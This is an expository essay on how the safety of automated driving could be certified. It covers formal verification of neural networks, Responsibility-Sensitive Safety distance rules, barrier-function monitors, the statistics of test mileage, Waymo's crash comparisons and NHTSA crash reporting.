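A single ReLU can represent one condition. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 when at least one of the condition's three parts is true, and 0 when none is. The results for n conditions add up to n only if every condition holds, so the network's output can reach n if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

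This result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still have quick proofs. But a regulator that demands a proof can't know in advance whether the computation will finish in a minute or not at all.

### From aircraft to photographs

Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and took five inputs describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder. It output advice such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right".

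One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved two versions of it for 42 networks, one in about 8 hours of total running time and the other in about 3.5 hours. A property about distant, slower intruders took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Proofs over larger input sets could take much longer. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

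Reluplex found an input on which one network disagreed with the system's lookup table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulation. It also found that 35 networks broke a rule about how they should rate "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. That behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The rule was wrong, even though experts had written it and the system had only five inputs.

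The tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each within a 116-second limit. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, some about far larger networks.

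| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, the largest network in the table, has a perfect result, so size isn't the only thing that matters. The questions about it ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If an input hardly changes, most neurons can't change sign and few splits remain, so a proof about a huge network may be easy because it covers only a very small range of inputs.

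The traffic-sign networks are closer to driving. Two of the three recognised more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but for 36 of the 45 questions, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that the network misread. No tool proved any of the networks robust around any image. Each question allowed every pixel to change by between 1 and 15 steps, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers on 35% of the images.

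An authority would also have to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and the runner-up reported 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 results, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one question. The likely explanation is rounding, since the rules accept a counterexample even if it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A car's computer also rounds, whereas many proofs are about exact arithmetic. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

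### A steering network in fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied these methods to end-to-end driving. They trained four small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons, to steer a simulated car at 20 mph. Two were for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

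Instead of allowing arbitrary changes to pixels, the researchers rendered the same view with and without fog, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then had one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. For each view along the route, it calculated how far fog of any strength could shift the steering. The researchers averaged these shifts over the route and compared the result with a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees, the steering error that would take the car out of its lane if it lasted 1.85 seconds. They did the same for night and low sun.

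The verdicts matched what the car did in all six cases with a disturbance on the highway and in four of six on the arterial. In the other two, fog and night, the car stayed in its lane but the network failed verification. The verifier let the strength of the disturbance vary from one view to the next, which is harsher than anything the car encountered on its laps.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the figure of 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives. Only the arterial is an independent check. The network trained in clear conditions left its lane there on every lap in full fog, although its calculated steering shift in full fog was only 69% of the tolerance. It failed verification because the shift reached 101% at a fog strength of 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, but the laps took place in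 full fog, so thinner fog can't have caused the car to leave its lane. The calculation therefore gave the right verdict without explaining the failure. The car may have left its lane because, once it started to drift, the network received views of the road from positions outside the verified set.

The networks controlled only steering, and the researchers left out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element. They also stress that "certified" in their field means only that a bound stayed below a threshold, not that a vehicle is fit for the road.

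Current driving models are much larger. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 has about 11.08 billion parameters, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That is about 80 times as many as VGG16 and 850,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The model has also been tested on vehicles. Nvidia's paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), thanks staff for that testing.

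Its structure is a further obstacle. A 27-layer network processes the camera images, a 36-layer language model generates text piece by piece, and another 36-layer network refines the path in ten rounds. Bounds tend to loosen with every layer, and the competition's vision transformers had only two or three. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for a language model with 124 million parameters, but they cover individual attention layers, not the whole model. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives exact answers about changes to a few pixels, but only for networks with up to thousands of neurons. As these limits would suggest, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public research on end-to-end driving has produced mostly better benchmark results and few formal guarantees.

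### The set nobody can write down

The main difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that perception has no specification. To prove that a car always detects pedestrians, someone would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody can do.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives an example of a safety requirement in ordinary language: the controller "always predicts a RIGHT turn if the input image indicates a RIGHT turn". The word "indicates" is hard to define precisely. An engineer who could specify exactly which images indicate a right turn would already have a program that recognises them, and would have little need for the network.

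Robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from images that a person has already labelled. But the neighbourhood of a labelled image excludes many ordinary changes in a street scene. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step across a pale pavement, many pixels change from light to dark, and the new image lies far outside any neighbourhood of the original with an ε of 2/255.

These sets can be very small. In one group of the competition's questions, about vision for indoor robots, the tools must prove that the network still recognises an object when the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) as an example of the movement, a distance that a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in half a millionth of a second. α,β-CROWN succeeded in 93 of 100 cases.

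Making ε larger doesn't help much. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera could produce. The network may well fail on some of those, and the proof would then fail for a reason unrelated to driving.

A robust network can also be wrong. A network that had learned to recognize Koopman's orange shirts instead of people could pass a robustness proof around every training image, because an orange shirt is still orange after every pixel has changed by two steps.

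Some researchers use a second network to define the set of images. In one group of problems in the competition, a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the vehicle's distance and the others vary the surroundings. The tools must prove or disprove that a network's distance estimate from the image stays close to the distance given to the generator. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. These sets are more realistic than arbitrary pixel changes, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to an overturned lorry if the generator never produces one.

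*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) proves a bound on the probability that the whole system fails, without guaranteeing that its perception is correct. The method measures how often the perception network errs on recorded data for each environment condition, then uses those error rates in place of the network in the proof. The proof is rigorous, but the error rates are test results and hold only for conditions like those in the recordings.

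### A rule for safe distance

Proof works much better for the part of driving that people can describe with a few numbers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. The rule for following another car in the same lane requires a gap of at least

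d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The car in front brakes at b_max at most.

The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). For illustration, let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b_min 4 m/s² and b_max 8 m/s². The required gap is

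10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap is at least this large, the rear car stops in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rule requires the rear car to brake. A car that starts with a safe gap and always follows the rule therefore never hits the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this kind in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof shows that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of the lane. The researchers then translated the verified model into Python code while preserving the proof. An examiner can check every step of this work without looking at a neural network.

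The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 58.8 metres, and a car that keeps 40.4 metres may crash. If the front car hits a concrete barrier, it decelerates faster than any b_max based on braking. Assuming a larger b_max gives more protection but requires a longer gap, which other drivers will move into.

The assumptions about other road users are just as important. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. On a real road, another driver may cut in 10 metres ahead and brake, causing a crash. RSS can then show that the automated car wasn't responsible, which matters in court, but the crash has still happened. An authority should not take a proof that the car never causes a collision to mean that it will never be in one. Similar formulas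 describing how a careful driver behaves also serve as pass marks in scenario tests.

### Reachable sets and barriers

Reachability analysis calculates every position that each road user could reach during the next few seconds. A planned path is safe if the car never occupies space that another road user could have reached by that moment.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 8 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres to the side of the lane. The car is 4.5 metres long and travels at 10 m/s, so its rear passes her after 1.25 seconds. If she moves at no more than 2 m/s, she can't enter the lane for 1.5 seconds, and driving on is provably safe. If she might run at 4 m/s, she could be in the lane after 0.75 seconds, before the car has passed. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it should have slowed down earlier.

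Whether a driving system can be proved safe depends on the top speed assumed for pedestrians. If engineers assume that anyone may sprint in any direction, they get a strong guarantee but a car that can hardly drive past a busy pavement. Assuming that people keep walking as they are makes the car more useful but weakens the guarantee. Engineers can't use mathematics to choose between these assumptions. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) points out that other people's intentions are critical for safety but often unknown.

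A control barrier function turns the same idea into a limit on each command. Engineers choose a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car has some safety margin and zero at the limit of safety. The controller may reduce h, but only slowly when h is small. In symbols, dh/dt must be at least −γh, where γ sets how quickly the car may use up its safety margin.

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. The condition then becomes a limit on the acceleration u:

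u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², with γ = 0.5 per second. At 65 metres from the obstacle, h is 40 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the car may not accelerate. At 40 metres, it must brake at 5 m/s² or more. At 25 metres, h is zero and it must brake fully. If a learned planner outputs a command for gentle acceleration at 40 metres, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest command within the limit.

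The guarantee holds only if every safe state has a permitted command that the car can carry out. On ice, full braking may deliver 2 m/s² instead of 8, which makes the calculation wrong. For complicated vehicles, engineers may train a small network to serve as h. Verifiers can sometimes check such a network over its whole range of states, because the state is a few numbers instead of an image. In the 2026 competition, safety certificates of this general kind had two to six state variables and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The best tools settled all 12 cases, and half of the certificates were false.

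### Monitors that override the planner

These methods can provide a guarantee for a car without proving anything about its learned planner. A monitor checks each proposed path against a rule based on a safe distance, a reachable set or a barrier function. If the path fails, a simpler controller takes over and brakes or follows a path that the monitor has already approved. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical end-to-end systems will need runtime mechanisms like these.

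The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The monitor must intervene while the fallback can still succeed, so it has to check that the car is safe now and could still stop safely after the next step. The fallback needs working brakes and power even if the main computer has failed. Stopping must also be safe, which isn't always true on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway.

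A second type of monitor checks whether the world matches the proof's assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors, derived from the proof, that measure how well a simulation agrees with the model of motion. In a car, such a monitor could detect that the vehicle in front has braked harder than b_max. Detecting this is useful for improving the model, but the original guarantee no longer applies at that moment.

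*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes formal methods as widely used to check that driving decisions satisfy traffic rules, but describes simulation and road tests as still essential.

### What happens when perception is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on positions and speeds supplied by the perception system. Engineers can allow for small errors in them. If the measured gap in the RSS example may be wrong by 2 metres and the front car's speed by 1 m/s, calculating with the worst values raises the required gap from 40.4 to 44.8 metres. The proof still holds if the errors stay within those limits, so an examiner knows to check them.

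No margin helps if perception fails to report a car or a pedestrian at all. The proven formulas apply only to reported objects, so the monitor, like any other rule-checking layer, cannot detect the danger.

An authority can therefore reasonably certify a statement such as "this car keeps a safe distance from every vehicle it detects, provided that its brakes achieve 4 m/s² and the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s²". Such a statement is useful because it rules out a whole class of planning errors and identifies what remains to be measured. But no proof about the planner or its monitor can establish how often the car fails to detect a vehicle or a person on real roads.

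## How much driving would show that a system is safe?

The obvious way to find out how often a car fails is to let it drive and count the failures. This doesn't require anyone to interpret the network or define a pedestrian, and it measures what matters most, whether people get hurt. But serious crashes are rare, so a car has to drive a very long way before the count gives a reliable estimate.

### The basic calculation

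If crashes of a given kind happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of r per mile (a Poisson process), the probability of no such crash in n miles is e^(−rn).

An examiner wants to show that a car's true rate is below some limit r. If the rate were exactly at the limit, the car could still complete n miles without a crash by luck, with probability e^(−rn). For confidence C, the examiner needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

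n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. The car therefore has to drive about three times the average distance between crashes without having one.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, made the calculation well known. With a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time, n is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

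The human death rate has changed since then, but not enough to matter much. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which reduces the required distance to 224 million miles, because the distance falls as the human death rate rises. The paper puts the rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the required distance for any of those years is between about 214 and 272 million miles.

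These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the car needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion at the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even a system with half the human death rate would probably fail the 275-million-mile test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

### Proving an improvement

A pass shows only that the system is probably no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is slightly better takes far more driving, because a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

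Suppose a system really causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Let m be the number of deaths that humans would cause over the test distance. The system would cause about 0.8m, and its count would typically vary by about √(0.8m), the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with 95% confidence, the gap of 0.2m has to be about 2.49 standard deviations:

0.2m = 2.49 × √(0.8m), so m ≈ 124.

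At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving leads to 124 deaths in about 11 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars would need over 500 years to drive that far.

Large improvements are easier to prove. A system with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a good chance of showing that it is better within about 580 million miles, and could still do so with two deaths in that distance. But neither the developer nor the authority knows in advance how good the system is.

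Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before public use can't by itself show that a system is safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road. This is a serious problem for type approval, because the authority has to decide before the best evidence exists. Under self-certification, the evidence can accumulate while the cars are in use, but the public bears the risk during that time.

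### Counting injuries instead

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. RAND put the American rates in 2015 at 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. At that injury rate, about 3.8 million miles without an injury would be enough for the basic test, and proving a 20% improvement would take about 160 million miles instead of 11 billion. (Several people are often hurt in the same crash, so a proper study counts crashes with injuries.)

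Insurance claims accumulate even faster, because people claim for minor damage, such as a dented door, that they wouldn't report to the police. Liability claims are also more useful for judging the driver, because they concern damage that the insured party may have to pay for. Being hit while waiting at a red light normally doesn't lead to such a claim.

The disadvantage is that an examiner who wants to know about deaths then has to assume that they fall in about the same proportion as injuries. This may be wrong for a machine, which might be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions in traffic and still have a rare fault that causes it to hit someone at full speed.

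### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost as far as the often-cited 275 million miles. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

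Waymo's published rates and percentages imply roughly the following counts. The intervals in the last column are calculated from these counts and assume the human rate is known exactly, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Crashes involving | Expected for humans | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
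| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The figure for serious injuries is the most impressive but also the least certain, because it depends on only three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes count as serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Another three serious crashes would double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

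Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show with statistical significance whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, so it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and includes fatal crashes in the broader categories instead. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo also cites a study in which its system avoided most of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, but that was in simulation.

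In September 2026, Waymo described the data as "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, assuming at least one injured person per crash. The estimate is reasonable, but its accuracy depends on the crash rate for human drivers used to calculate the expected number.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the expected injury crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from 2021 to 2024 on driverless cars from several companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

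Other drivers may not be to blame for most of the remaining crashes, because a car that brakes abruptly for no good reason can also get hit from behind. The car that stopped beside the traffic cone on Motional's track might have been hit this way in traffic. Jang considers this possibility and finds no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact. That evidence is only indirect, since a car that was stationary when it was hit could have stopped suddenly or gradually.

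### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver in the area, which critics can fairly call a low standard. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that a rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The reductions would still be substantial under a stricter standard. If, as before, a tenth of all driving causes half of all crashes, the other drivers have 56% of the average crash rate. Compared with theirs, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be 68% lower, instead of 82%. The UN's "competent and careful" driver might do better than these drivers.

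Human drivers in newer cars are another possible benchmark, because newer cars have better safety equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo analysed liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that these cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with humans driving the latest generation of vehicles, they had 86% and 90% fewer. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

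Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may be wrong for particular cities.

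The human benchmark should also reflect the same mix of roads. If human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive half their miles in each, their average is four. A robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown should instead be compared with 5.2, which is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2. Waymo adjusts its benchmark this way, using small areas of each city.

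Quartz (2026) overstates the comparison by describing it as one with human drivers on identical routes. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and its five cities get almost no snow. Quartz also notes the objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A regulator should treat the result as evidence about city streets in mild climates.

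Some comparisons also make a fleet look more dangerous than it is. Official summaries usually count crashes, while a fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles crashed. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear over 70% more dangerous if its rate were compared with the lower figure.

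Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and makes injuries inside the car a poor measure of how well they drive. In Jang's sample of more severe driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes by human drivers. Among occupied automated cars the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the benefit.

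### Who does the counting?

Waymo's staff wrote most of the studies behind these figures, and the company has a lot to gain from the result. But it has made its work unusually easy to check. Several of the papers have passed peer review, and anyone can download the crash list, match it to the federal reports and repeat the calculations. Outsiders still have to trust Waymo for the mileage.

An independent analysis by Jang, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Police-reportable crashes include many in which nobody was hurt, so this figure is consistent with the 82%. The analysis is stronger evidence than another study by Waymo would be, because the institute decided for itself which crashes to compare.

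The written descriptions of crashes deserve more suspicion, because companies write them and an examiner who relied on them would get too favourable a picture of the companies' cars. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions into types. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded on the federal form indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. From the description alone, the model classified seven of them that way. Some descriptions also leave out important facts. In 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the model classified the crash as not reportable.

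These data also leave out some harms. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too. If a robotaxi stops in a cycle lane and a cyclist swerves around it into the path of a lorry, the crash will not count against the robotaxi. This exclusion makes the comparison fair, but if robotaxis caused such crashes more often than human drivers do, the data wouldn't show it. The data also omit cases in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without causing a collision.

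### From one version to the next

All of this evidence comes from past driving, but a certificate applies to the software that will drive in the future. The basic calculation assumes a constant rate, which requires the same system in the same conditions, and each software update changes the system.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* puts its total at 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so it drove between 3.5 and 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Suppose each version stays on the road for four weeks and drives 15 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes, three crashes with a serious injury or death, and fewer than 0.2 deaths. Four weeks would therefore be enough to show that a version causes far fewer injuries than humans do, but a regulator could learn almost nothing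 about deaths before the next version was ready.

A large total can also hide a less safe software version. If the latest version had three times Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes over its four weeks and 15 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%. Someone who looked at those four weeks separately would see about 30 injury crashes instead of 10 and could give a warning, but only after the crashes had happened.

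Developers can reasonably argue that evidence from an old version still applies to a new one. The new version usually shares much with the old one, including its sensors and most of its training data. Before releasing it, the developer can check that it does at least as well in situations that the old version handled. If many earlier updates passed these checks and none made the fleet more dangerous, the next one probably won't either.

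Waymo's history gives this argument some support. A company study of its first 7.1 million miles, which Jang cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The current figure is 82%, and the fleet has become far larger and received new software since that study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark has also changed.

The argument is weaker than it appears, because a small change to a trained network can affect behaviour the developer did not intend to change. An engineer who replaces a brake pad knows which parts of the car to test again. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so an update meant to improve merging might make it worse at recognising people in reflective clothing. The developer will find this only if its tests include such people.

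A record of successful updates is also limited evidence of safety. If a developer has released 20 updates and none was dangerous, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that each update's chance of being dangerous is below about 14%, because at 14% a run of 20 good updates would still happen about 5% of the time. This assumes that the developer keeps using the same process and that somebody would have noticed a dangerous update.

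One compromise is to give less weight to miles driven with the previous version. If an authority counts each of those miles as half a mile, 250 million of them count as 125 million for the new version. Insurers do something similar when they price a new risk, combining their limited experience of it with experience of similar risks. They call the weight credibility, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies the idea to automated vehicles that move into new operating conditions.

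The result depends heavily on the weight given to old miles, and an authority issuing a safety certificate has no good way to choose that weight. An insurer that gets it wrong can raise next year's premium, but an authority that gives old miles too much weight may approve a car that kills someone.

Waymo defends combining data from different software versions by pointing out that research on automatic braking often combines systems from several manufacturers. This is a good defence of using the combined data to measure the technology's effect so far. Waymo itself treats the safety of a new release as a separate question, for which it relies on a safety assessment before deployment. An authority should accept this distinction and ask to see the assessment.

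### New cities and hard places

Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions even if the software stays the same. The human rate of injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark also varies, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Lower crash rates in five American cities are decent evidence about a similar sixth city, but little evidence about January driving in Munich, where Waymo plans to launch.

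Even within one city, the total mileage can be misleading, because most miles are easy. Suppose a car drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them, or 2.75 million, on unlit roads at night. By the same formula, this shows only that its death rate on those roads is below 109 per 100 million miles, 100 times the average human rate. The other 272 million miles don't help unless there is reason to think that driving in daylight predicts driving in the dark. The difference in pedestrian braking between the two is a reason to doubt that it does.

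A developer could also improve its average crash rate by driving more on quiet roads. An authority should therefore ask for miles and crashes in each kind of condition, even though this leaves fewer crashes in each group and widens the uncertainty intervals. Accelerated testing is meant to make up for the shortage of crashes by concentrating on rare and dangerous situations, usually in a simulator.

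### What American companies must report

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most other companies because, as Jang notes, only a few operators publish how far their vehicles have driven. Researchers have made some comparisons. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes one between human Uber drivers, supervised test cars, and driverless cars from Waymo and its former rival Cruise, all in San Francisco. But most evidence on the crash rates of driverless cars comes from Waymo, and another company's network may behave quite differently.

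The crashes are easier to find. Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required named companies to report them under its Standing General Order, which covers both ADS and driver assistance ("Level 2" in the order). According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the order names 106 companies. They must report a crash if they learn of it, it happened on a public road, and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

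A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if there was property damage and at least one of these is true: the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something rather than being hit.

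NHTSA introduced these thresholds when it amended the order in June 2025. Previously, companies had to report ADS crashes with even less damage, and several companies often had to report the same crash. The amendment also removed some fields from the form, including the zip code, which researchers need to compare a crash with others in the same area. Waymo reports that the zip code field returned in September 2025.

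An American agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this. The office last approved collection under the order in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for an extension in March 2026, and in May, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it asked for a three-year "reinstatement", presumably because the old approval had expired. Both requests keep the streamlined rules.

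NHTSA uses the reports mainly to find crashes to investigate, and they are well suited to that. Journalists and competitors also use them to rank companies, which doesn't work because the order doesn't require companies to report their miles. A company with 400 crashes in 100 million miles has 20 times as many crashes as one with 20 in 2 million, but the second company's crash rate is two and a half times as high. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes, for example, that most Level 2 reports concern Tesla, which reflects the number of Teslas on the road more than the risk per mile.

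Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. A company's crash total might have fallen after June 2025 because its cars had improved, because they drove less, or because it no longer had to report minor crashes. For driver assistance, companies report only the crashes they learn about. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send data after a crash will learn of more crashes, and may look less safe as a result.

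Even counting the crashes correctly takes work. Jang started with 3,773 ADS filings and was left with 2,668 separate crashes after removing duplicates, crashes in car parks and cases in which the ADS was not verifiably switched on. Companies also fill in the form differently. For a car without a human driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, whereas Cruise entered a remote one. A search for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that selects "none" returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

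A tow-away often doesn't indicate a bad crash when the towed car is a robotaxi, because robotaxi companies send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted a tow of either vehicle as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of crashes for automated cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

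### Why disengagements mislead

Before driverless fleets had enough crashes to count, people often compared companies by how often their systems disengaged, meaning that a test driver took over or the system handed back control. For years, California required companies testing there to report these disengagements. A company with one disengagement per 10,000 miles looked ten times better than a company with one per 1,000 miles.

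How often a test driver takes over depends as much on the driver as on the system. A cautious driver takes over whenever a situation looks slightly unusual, though most of those situations would have ended harmlessly. A company can improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer, which makes testing more dangerous, or by testing on emptier roads. Its figures will get worse if it moves from a quiet suburb to a busy city centre to find its system's weaknesses, even though that testing is more useful.

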